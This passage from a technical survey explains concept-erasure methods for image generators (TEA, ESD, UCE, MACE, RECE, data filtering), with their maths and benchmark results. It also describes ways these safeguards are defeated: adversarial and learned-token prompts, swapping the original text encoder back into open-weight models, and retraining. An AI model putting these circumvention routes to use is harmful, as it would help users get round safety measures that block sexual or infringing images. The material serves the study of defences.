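Farashah and colleagues use a theorem to connect this training game to the pictures. As before, $h(c)$ is the probability that the denoiser draws the concept when it receives the vectors $c$. The concept risk of a source of prompts is the chance that a random prompt from it produces the concept, which is the average of $h(\tau'(p))$ over that source. Let $R_c$ and $R_a$ be the risks for concept prompts and harmless prompts, respectively, and let $D_c$ and $D_a$ be the corresponding distributions of vectors that the edited encoder produces.

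The theorem needs a measure of how different these distributions are. Consider a classifier $\eta$ that examines vectors and flags some of them. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a chosen class can achieve between the shares it flags:

$$d(D_a, D_c) = 2 \sup_{\eta} \Bigl|\, \Pr_{z \sim D_a}[\eta(z) = 1] - \Pr_{z \sim D_c}[\eta(z) = 1] \,\Bigr|.$$

The bound is then

$$R_c \;\le\; R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(D_a, D_c).$$

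Suppose that harmless prompts produce a cat 1% of the time, and that the best classifier flags 12% of the vectors from cat prompts and 4% of those from harmless prompts. Half the divergence is the difference between those two rates, 8 percentage points, so cat prompts can produce a cat at most 9% of the time.

The proof uses classifiers that flag a vector whenever $h$ exceeds some threshold $s$. Each classifier's gap is at most half the divergence. Because $h$ lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the probability that $h$ exceeds $s$, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The difference between $R_c$ and $R_a$ is therefore the average of these gaps, so it is also at most half the divergence.

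Each part of the training addresses one term. The preservation loss keeps $R_a$ low by keeping harmless prompts close to their old vectors, and the discriminator game pushes the divergence down. Farashah and colleagues also prove that, if both networks are flexible enough, the game has an equilibrium at which the two distributions are identical and the discriminator can do no better than chance. However, the proof does not guarantee that five seconds of training will reach that equilibrium.

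### Results against other methods

Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on three published sets of prompts designed to make restrained models produce sexual images. The table gives the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures how much a set of images differs from a reference set, here apparently the unedited model's images.

| Method | Network changed | Attack success rate | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
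|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.6% | 31.45 | not given |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% | 30.72 | 13.96 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.2% | 30.48 | 14.08 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.4% | 29.17 | 14.37 |
| GLoCE | Denoiser | 3.1% | 30.16 | 13.98 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 32.6% | 30.55 | 11.96 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 43.4% | 31.28 | 11.75 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 56.0% | 31.10 | 10.34 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that erasure in the text encoder is more robust. The table supports this only in part. The three best methods in the table edit the encoder, but so does the worst. GLoCE performs nearly as well as the best three by adding small modules to the denoiser, although these slow generation by about 20%. TEA improves on DES and AdvUnlearn mostly in image quality and training time.

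The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. On one of the three prompt sets, Farashah and colleagues measured 45.6% for ESD, while Ahn and Jung measured 8.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a nearly identical model. The two teams' ESD figures for the other two sets are identical.

TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer design with three text encoders. Farashah and colleagues trained each encoder against its own discriminator. The average attack success rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, compared with 24.9% for DES. Quality fell more than on the older model, with the CLIP score dropping from 32.25 to 31.13, compared with 32.12 for DES.

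An edited encoder can be reused in another generator that has the same kind of encoder. When Farashah and colleagues put two of the edited encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training, the detection rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Many of the remaining detections were of clothed people. A second detector, which judges whether an image is unsafe rather than finding body parts, gave a rate below 1% on two sets of prompts and 16.5% on the third.

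An edited encoder transfers less reliably when the denoiser has changed. AdvUnlearn's encoder, trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4, reduced the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% on version 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% on DreamShaper, a customised model. Each denoiser has its own $h$, so vectors that are harmless for one may be harmful for another.

### Painters, celebrities and other bystanders

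Erasing an artist with TEA also changes pictures in other artists' styles. Farashah and colleagues measured the perceptual distance between pictures from the original and edited models. When Van Gogh was erased, the distance was 0.40 for prompts that referred to him and 0.18 for prompts that referred to other artists. For the painter Kelly McKernan, the distances were 0.38 and 0.22. GLoCE was more selective when erasing McKernan, with distances of 0.35 and 0.01.

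The results for celebrities are stronger. After TEA erased one, five or ten people, a face recogniser identified them in fewer than 1% of the pictures. It still found a face in at least 96.8%, so the edited model was drawing other people. ESD produced a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of its pictures, which made its erasure look better than it was. Erasing more people with TEA did more damage to pictures of other celebrities. The recogniser identified 100 celebrities who were not targets 89.7% of the time after TEA erased one person and 82.6% after it erased ten.

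CLIP scores and FID can miss this sort of damage. Yousaf and colleagues used the TIFA test, which uses about 25,000 questions to check whether pictures contain the objects, colours and numbers that the prompts requested. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3, compared with 71.6 for DES, 63.1 for AdvUnlearn and 60.1 for Safe-CLIP. DES had a better FID than the unedited model, yet its score on questions about food was 13 points lower.

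Their explanation is that the edits squeeze harmless prompts together. For $B$ harmless prompts with normalised vectors $z_i$ and mean $\bar z$, they define the spread as

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2 .$$

DES reduced the spread to 0.80 of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 0.72. The question categories whose spread shrank most under DES also tended to lose the most accuracy. When the spread shrinks, "two dogs" and "three dogs" may end up too close together for the denoiser to treat them differently. Preservation losses like those in TEA and DES do little to prevent this, because they measure how far each prompt has moved from its old position, not how far it is from its neighbours.

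The damage seems partly repairable. Yousaf and colleagues added terms to DES that penalise shrinkage and preserve similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, while the average attack success rate was 1.2%, close to the 1.0% for DES alone. They did not test TEA, so its loss on such questions is unknown.

### What the separability test measures

The bound promises little unless the divergence is actually small. To check, Farashah and colleagues averaged each prompt's token vectors at every layer of the encoder and trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors. If $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate on new prompts, the score is

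$$2(1 - 2\varepsilon),$$

which is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance. In the original encoder the two kinds of prompt were separable at every layer. TEA lowered the score at every transformer layer, most of all in the last ones. As a control, they compared concept prompts with unrelated captions, and there the score stayed near 2. The edit had therefore not merged all prompts into one.

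This is evidence that the training works as designed, but it does not show that the divergence in the bound is small. The theorem requires a class of classifiers that includes the thresholds on $h$, and $h$ comes from running an entire denoiser. Such a network may still respond differently to vectors that a linear classifier cannot separate. Averaging also discards information available to the denoiser, which receives each token's vector separately. The discriminator classifies tokens one at a time, so it could miss a signal carried by a combination of tokens that each look ordinary.

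A good result also does not seem to require a low score. DES lowered the separability score less than TEA did, but its attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was almost the same. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives an upper limit. Concept prompts can remain easy to recognise as long as $h$ is low for their new vectors.

### Inputs that the edit does not cover

The bound also applies only to the average over the prompts that a developer sampled. A concept risk of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a cat, or that one prompt in a hundred always produces one. In the second case, someone who wants a cat can search for a prompt that always works. Still, the low attack success rates show that the edits extend well beyond their training prompts. Ahn and Jung's explanation is that, before the edit, the vectors of adversarial prompts pointed in roughly the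 same direction as the vector of the concept's name, so moving ordinary prompts for the concept also moved the adversarial ones.

Descriptions are harder to handle. To block Mario, the developer would have to think of prompts like "video game plumber" and add them to the concept prompts. Training would then also change what users get when they want an ordinary plumber. Farashah and colleagues' tests on artists and celebrities used prompts that referred to the person, so they do not show how well TEA handles descriptions.

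Recovery tests can also use inputs other than words. In one test, Zhang and colleagues learned a new token vector from pictures of the concept and inserted it into a prompt. Against AdvUnlearn, this brought back churches in 36% of trials and Van Gogh's style in 28%, compared with 6% and 2% for the strongest test that used ordinary tokens. The learned vector passes through the edited encoder, so the encoder can evidently still produce vectors for which $h$ is high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the success may come from the pictures used to learn the vector.

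Results on this test vary widely between teams. For sexual images, Zhang and colleagues reported a 39.4% success rate against AdvUnlearn, while Ahn and Jung reported 6.2%. In Ahn and Jung's version, the test succeeded only 35.1% of the time even on the unedited model.

Inputs other than text never reach the text encoder, so the unedited generator processes them. Tests that use no text at all exploit this. Ahn and Jung tested DES on an image-editing model, which takes a picture as well as a prompt. They used adversarial prompts and, in some cases, adversarially altered pictures. A detector flagged 20.1% of the results, compared with 58.2% without DES. It had already flagged 15.6% of the input pictures, so DES removed most of the increase caused by the prompts and alterations. The test shows little about what the denoiser could draw if the request came through the picture alone.

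Farashah and colleagues considered attackers who choose prompts or optimise them with full access to the model's parameters, but explicitly excluded attackers who change the parameters. They left for future work the problem of resisting relearning, in which someone retrains the erased model on a few examples of the concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examines whether erasure survives even retraining on an unrelated subject, a particular dog.

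Users of an open-weight model may be able to undo the edit without retraining. Because a developer can install an edited encoder in a generator without changing the denoiser, a user can also put the original encoder back. CLIP and T5 are standard components that anyone can download, and the denoiser will respond to their vectors as it did before the edit.

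## The case for changing the generator's weights

A developer can avoid the problem of a replaceable text encoder by editing the denoiser. Developers usually train the denoiser themselves, so they can edit it before anyone else has a copy. If a developer lowers $h$ for cats before release, every downloaded copy contains the change, and users have no filter or extra module to switch off.

Users could easily disable the filter that came with the first version of Stable Diffusion. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) argued that erasing a concept from the parameters with their method, ESD, would make the weights "safe to distribute", even to people with full access to them.

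Nobody can switch off an edit to the generator's weights the way they can switch off a filter. But the edited model may still be able to produce the concept, and a user can also train it further. The argument for editing also assumes that the unedited weights stay private. Most of the experiments edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights anyone can download, so they test the methods but don't protect anyone.

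### Reversing the guidance

ESD needs only the concept's name. It starts from a frozen original model with parameters $\theta_0$ and trains a copy, $\theta$. The aim is to make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues take the logarithm of this expression and differentiate it with respect to $x$. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of $\log P(c \mid x)$ is the gradient of $\log P(x \mid c)$ minus that of $\log P(x)$. A denoiser's noise predictions estimate these gradients, up to a scaling factor, so the aim becomes a target for the edited model's prediction:

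$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The bracket is how much the word "cat" changes the original model's prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it. Suppose one entry of the predicted noise is 2 without a prompt and 3 with "cat". With $\eta = 1$, training pushes the edited model to predict 1 when the prompt is "cat".

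At each training step, the edited copy partly denoises an image using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen original then makes both predictions for that image, and training moves the copy's prediction towards the target. After 1,000 steps, the copy steers away from cats without a negative prompt.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image, and suits cases where the model should avoid a painter's style when the prompt names the painter. ESD-u trains all the other layers and is meant for content that can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mainly changed pictures whose prompts named him, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other painters' styles.

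A larger $\eta$ erases more but does more damage to pictures of other things. In a test on sexual images, ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered the accuracy of ordinary object pictures by 7%. With $\eta = 10$ it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

A related method, Concept Ablation, trains the model towards an anchor. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the general objective for this kind of training:

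$$\min_\theta \bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,a) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

If the anchor $a$ is "animal", the edited model learns to treat a request for a cat as a request for an animal.

### Calculating new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, avoid training altogether. Each cross-attention layer multiplies a token's vector $c$ by one matrix to get its key and by another to get its value. Their method, UCE, replaces these matrices and leaves the rest of the denoiser alone. For an original matrix $W_0$, it finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises

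$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 .$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, each with an anchor $a_i$, and $P$ is the list of concepts to preserve. The first sum is small when "cat" gives the key or value that its anchor used to give. The second is small when the preserved concepts give the same output as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

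$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} W_0 a_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} W_0 c_j c_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, so later versions add a penalty for any change to $W$. *Empty SPACE* (2026), an extension of UCE, explains that this term guarantees the inverse and also helps preserve other concepts.

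UCE can erase many concepts at once. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. Erasing 100 lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.32 to 30.08, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, designed a method for erasing up to 100 concepts. It also deals with the words around a concept's name, because their vectors hold some information about the concept. MACE has three steps:

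1. It solves a least-squares problem like UCE's for the surrounding words. Their keys and values become the ones that the same words would have if the prompt said "sky" instead of "airplane".
2. It trains a small adapter for each concept, adding a matrix $\Delta W$ that is the product of two thin matrices and therefore has few parameters.
3. It merges all the adapters into a single set of matrices.

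The adapter training in the second step minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l} \bigl\lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $S$ contains the tokens of the concept's name and $A^{i}_{t,l}$ records how strongly each image position attends to token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$. The mask $M$ marks where the object is in a training picture, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Training therefore weakens attention to the name wherever the object would form. It concentrates on later denoising steps because the early ones settle only a rough outline, such as a face. Changing those could affect everyone who shares a first name with an erased celebrity.

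Simply averaging the adapters makes them interfere with one another. MACE instead looks for one matrix $W^*$ that gives the same output for each concept as that concept's own adapter. With $W'$ for the matrix after the first step and $e$ for the vectors of prompts that mention concept $i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{e} \lVert W^* e - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e \rVert^2$$

plus a preservation term like UCE's. The result is an ordinary set of weights, with no separate adapters for a user to remove.

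### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of a real generator. Suppose that text vectors have three entries, which stand for cat, dog and savanna. The layer $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so its output equals its input. A developer wants to redirect cats to dogs without affecting dogs or lions, where a lion is part cat and part savanna:

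| Input | Vector | Output before | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Lion | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

UCE can meet all three requirements exactly, because none of the three vectors is a combination of the others. The layer is linear, so its output for lion must be 0.6 times its output for cat plus 0.8 times its output for savanna:

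$$(0.6,\,0,\,0.8) = 0.6\,(0,\,1,\,0) + 0.8\;W(0,0,1).$$

Solving for the last term gives

$$W(0,0,1) = (0.75,\,-0.75,\,1).$$

The edit raises the cat component of the savanna input's output from 0 to 0.75. The cat input no longer contributes to the lion's cat component, so the savanna input has to provide all of it. If the developer kept savanna unchanged instead, lion would become (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is part dog, so the edit can't preserve both.

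Preserving a concept's relatives can therefore make the concept reachable again through a previously unrelated input. In this example, the concept is only partly reachable. No input gives the old cat output (1, 0, 0), because every output that contains some cat contains a third more savanna than cat. The most cat-like direction the edited layer can produce is the lion's.

The example leaves out most of a real generator. Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, and the denoiser has many cross-attention layers, each with separate matrices for keys and values. Softmax and the later layers are nonlinear, and a small cat component may not be enough to draw a cat. The text encoder may also never produce the vector needed to exploit the opening.

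Real edits also involve compromises that this example avoids. When the developer lists more concepts than the vectors have entries, UCE usually can't meet every requirement, so it minimises the total error. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that minimising the total error changes the output for a preserved concept if its vector overlaps enough with the erased concept's. Their method requires the edit to leave $W$'s output unchanged for every preserved vector. In the example this gives the same $W$, so stricter preservation would not close the path.

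### Erasing what the first edit missed

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that a real model edited with UCE no longer generated the erased concept from its name but did generate it from another text vector. They did not test whether preserving related concepts had caused this.

Their method, RECE, finds such vectors and erases them too. Let $W_l$ be the original key and value matrices and $W_l'$ the edited ones. RECE looks for the vector $c'$ whose outputs in the edited model come closest to the outputs that the concept's vector $c$ used to give:

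$$\min_{c'} \sum_l \lVert W_l' c' - W_l c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2 .$$

It then applies UCE again with $c'$ as the concept to erase, and can repeat both steps. Like UCE, it calculates everything directly, and an edit takes about three seconds. Gong and colleagues added the second term to keep $c'$ small, because erasing a large $c'$ badly damaged unrelated pictures, whereas erasing a zero vector would change nothing.

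In the worked example, the edited layer's closest match to the old cat output is (0.36, 0, 0.48), a weaker version of lion. Erasing the input that produces it would therefore conflict with preserving lion.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues describe how STEREO addresses the same problem in two training stages. The first searches for prompts that bring the concept back. The second fine-tunes the model to resist them, using an objective that combines the predictions for several prompts. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO passes a recovery test that other methods fail, but that it reduces image quality.

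### Moving the parameters away from a concept

Gradient ascent and task vectors use pictures of the concept to change the denoiser. Gradient ascent reverses the original training objective by adjusting $\theta$ to increase the noise-prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ on those pictures. The error has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point and damages the whole model if it runs for too long. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used 500 generated pictures for each concept and stopped after 60 steps for most concepts and after 10 for two others.

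The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better. The difference between the copy's parameters, $\theta_c$, and the original parameters is the task vector, which the developer then subtracts from the original:

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_c - \theta_0).$$

Suppose that training on cat pictures raises one parameter from 2.0 to 2.1. With $\alpha = 1.75$, the strength that Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used, the edited model's value is $2.0 - 1.75 \times 0.1 = 1.825$. The method assumes that if a change in one direction makes the model better at generating cats, the opposite change makes it worse.

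Choosing $\alpha$ is the difficult part. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes raising it until the pictures no longer resemble the concept. Testing only prompts that contain the concept's name can lead to too low a value, so the procedure also tests learned token vectors that evoke the concept.

### Suppressing a concept during generation

An operator can also get some of the effect of an erasure without changing any parameters. Uni-AdaVD, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, changes the values in the attention layers while the model generates a picture. If $v$ is the value of a token in the prompt and $\hat v$ is the value that represents the concept, the method replaces $v$ with

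$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\hat v^{\top} v}{\hat v^{\top} \hat v}\,\hat v .$$

With $\delta = 1$, this removes the entire component of $v$ in the concept's direction. If the worked example's vectors were values, erasing cat would turn lion, (0.6, 0, 0.8), into (0, 0, 0.8), which has no cat component but no longer represents lion either.

To limit this damage, Zhou and colleagues let $\delta$ depend on how similar the two values are:

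$$\delta = \frac{s}{1 + \exp\bigl(-p\,[\cos(\hat v, v) - \kappa_l]\bigr)} .$$

Here $s$ is the largest possible value of $\delta$, $p$ sets how sharply $\delta$ rises with similarity, and $\kappa_l$ is a threshold for layer $l$. Tokens close to the concept lose nearly all of the matching component, or more if $s$ exceeds 1, and distant tokens lose little. In FLUX, the method changes only the text values, and only in the blocks that still process text and image separately, because the two are too closely mixed in later blocks.

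Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OrthoEraser* that the same kind of overlap causes the damage to harmless pictures. Their method, which also acts during generation, identifies harmless features that would change if the unwanted ones were removed, then subtracts only the part of the unwanted signal that does not overlap with those harmless features.

These methods suit a hosted service, where the operator can add or remove concepts at any time, but users of an open-weight model can skip the extra step.

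### Results on ordinary prompts

When a prompt directly names the erased concept, weight-level erasure usually works well. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked with an image classifier whether pictures showed what the prompt had asked for. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Churches were the main failure, with accuracy still at 54.2% after erasure. In some of those pictures, the edit had removed the crosses but left the building.

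Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues repeated the test with UCE. Accuracy on the erased object fell to 2.6%. Accuracy on the other objects was 79.8%, slightly higher than in the unedited model, even though the researchers had not listed any concepts to preserve.

ESD-x also worked well at erasing modern artists' styles. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The artists' own works averaged 3.85, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. Erasing the style with ESD-x lowered the average to 1.12, while giving the unedited model a negative prompt lowered it to 2.22.

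Lu, Kriplani and colleagues compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a similar test with ten kinds of object. The unedited model's pictures of these objects scored about 78%.

| Method | What the developer does | Accuracy on the erased concept | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Recalculates keys and values | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | Repeats UCE on recovered vectors | 4.0% | 71.7% |
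| ESD-x | Reverses guidance in cross-attention | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Reverses guidance in other layers | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | Subtracts a learned change | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | Searches for prompts, then retrains | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the training error | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven pass this test, and their scores on the erased concept differ by less than five points. They differ much more in how well they preserve other concepts, and would differ far more still under recovery tests.

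The small differences in erasure are not a reliable way to rank the methods. ESD-u left more of the target objects than UCE did in Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues' comparison, but fewer in the comparison by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, who trained ESD for 200 steps instead of 1,000, at twice the learning rate. In tests on sexual images, Gong and colleagues found that ESD-u removed more than UCE, while Zhou and colleagues found that UCE removed more than ESD.

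Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use several as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its method with ESD-x, Concept Ablation, UCE and RECE, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies ESD to flow-matching models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE because it works on different kinds of generator, but rules out MACE for models that generate a picture piece by piece. Zhou and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 includes MACE and STEREO but leaves out gradient ascent and task vectors.

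The older methods do less well on newer generators. Zhou and colleagues erased sexual content from three models and counted how often a detector still found nudity on a standard set of prompts:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 406 | 351 | 460 |
| Concept Ablation | 269 | 212 | 371 |
| ESD | 83 | 194 | 375 |
| UCE | 56 | 131 | 162 |
| RECE | 39 | 109 | 154 |
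| EraseAnything | not given | 40 | 126 |
| Uni-AdaVD (during generation) | 26 | 60 | 146 |

ESD removed 80% of the detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 18% on FLUX. Zhou and colleagues note that many methods designed for the older architecture cannot be transferred directly to the newer models, because these handle text and image tokens differently. EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method designed for the newer models, did better on both of them than any other method in the table. After this edit, FLUX still produced more than a quarter as many detections as before, on prompts that nobody had optimised to get around the edit.

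## The case for keeping a concept out of the training data

Prompt filters, encoder edits and weight-level erasure are all applied to a model that has already learned the concept. A developer can instead remove pictures of the concept before training. The strongest version of the argument for this is that a model trained without any pictures of cats has no ability to draw one, so no prompt or unusual input can bring it out.

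Keeping a concept out of the training data would avoid several weaknesses of later repairs. If a model had never been trained on cats, for example, a user would gain nothing by replacing an edited text encoder with the original, because the denoiser would never have learned to turn the encoder's vectors into cats. There would also be no unedited copy of the model to leak. Unlike the other methods, data filtering can also satisfy a copyright owner who, like Disney, objects to the training itself.

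OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* argues for strict filtering because a company can teach a model more later, but making it forget what it has learned is much harder.

The best measurements of this advantage come from language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering did not noticeably hurt performance on other subjects. The filtered models were also ten times more robust to deliberate retraining than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar advantage over safeguards added after training, in tests of up to 10,000 retraining steps.

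### Generators trained on filtered data

OpenAI checked its filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with and without filtering. The filtered version generally produced less sexual and violent material when asked for it, but was more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version drew mostly men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filtering classifiers were biased too.

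OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A classifier estimates whether a picture $x$ came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and the training error for that picture is multiplied by

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} .$$

Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so the developer counts each dog picture twice. With weights like these, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the most serious material. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this approach provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

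Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The filter removed so many pictures of people that users had to work harder to generate good images of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains.

The filter may still have reduced misuse. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted the modified versions of each Stable Diffusion generation on a large model-sharing site:

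| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per other variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No details published | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but that overstates the filter's effect because people modified version 2 less for every purpose. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and only about 930 of version 2. Relative to these, sexual variants became about 2.5 times rarer. The filter may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity, since users complained about the filter. Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in architecture and users' preferences may also have contributed.

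One such change was a new text encoder. Users found that artists' names no longer produced the artists' styles, and suspected that Stability AI had removed the artists' work from the training data. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque of Stability AI denied this and attributed the change to the new encoder. A model that doesn't respond to a name may therefore still have been trained on the concept.

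Filtering training data has a mixed record in newer models. Alibaba said it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data of its video generator Wan 2.1, yet Kamachee and colleagues found the model disproportionately popular for sexual content. Alibaba published too little about the filter to show why. Black Forest Labs filtered the data for its FLUX.2 models and then fine-tuned them to suppress unwanted concepts. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that, in outside tests with about 3,800 prompts, the fine-tuning removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions. Filtering had apparently left many vulnerabilities in place. The tests did not measure how well the result survives retraining.

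Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3, released in July 2026, on more than a billion images. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, calls the images "safety-filtered" but does not state what share of images the filtering removed.

### Combining parts learned separately

A generator trained on pictures of avocados and chairs can often draw a chair shaped like an avocado, even if no training picture showed one. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. It limits what filtering the training data can do, because a developer who removes every picture of a combination may leave pictures of its parts.

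Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how this ability develops. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Of the eight possible combinations, the training data included only four: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. A new combination's distance from the training data is the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest combination in that data. A large blue triangle is at distance one, and a small blue triangle is at distance two.

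The models first learned the combinations in the training data. They began to draw those at distance one after about 20 passes through the data, and the small blue triangle after about 40. This last ability appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain that a picture is correct only if every property is correct, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. If a model has a probability $p$ of learning each ability at each time step, the probability that it has learned all $n$ abilities by step $t$ is

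$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)^t\bigr)^n .$$

With $p = 0.05$, a model has a 64% chance of having learned any one ability after 20 steps, but only a 26% chance of having learned all three. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%. In this simple account, leaving a combination out of the data only delays the model's ability to draw it, and the delay is modest because the number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of $n$. A developer who trains a model for long enough to make it good at everything else may well train it for long enough to draw the missing combination too.

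Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, ran similar experiments with a transformer. Models trained on three-quarters of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours drew all the missing ones correctly. With the total number of images fixed, accuracy rose as the training data covered more combinations, while more examples of the same combinations did not consistently improve it. This counts against filtering combinations out of a general-purpose generator's training data, which is varied by design.

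The models did much worse outside the range of their training data. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they were reliable only for radii from 3 to 24 pixels. After training on pictures of two to seven objects, they drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine. Some pairs of skills, such as shape and number, combined poorly even within the training range.

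So a training-data filter should work better if it removes a whole concept, such as blue, than if it removes only a combination, such as blue triangles. A model that has seen blue circles but no blue triangles might still combine blue with triangles, which should be harder for a model that has never seen blue. One reason Black Forest Labs gives for filtering is that users cannot combine an unwanted concept with acceptable ones if the model never learned it.

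Most concepts that people want to block are at least partly combinations of simpler parts. A cartoon mouse has round ears, white gloves and red shorts, which all appear in many other pictures. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that large models may have learned so many parts that many new things are closer to unseen combinations than to unseen concepts. If so, a developer would have to remove a lot of ordinary material to prevent a model from generating some concepts.

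### How rare a concept must be

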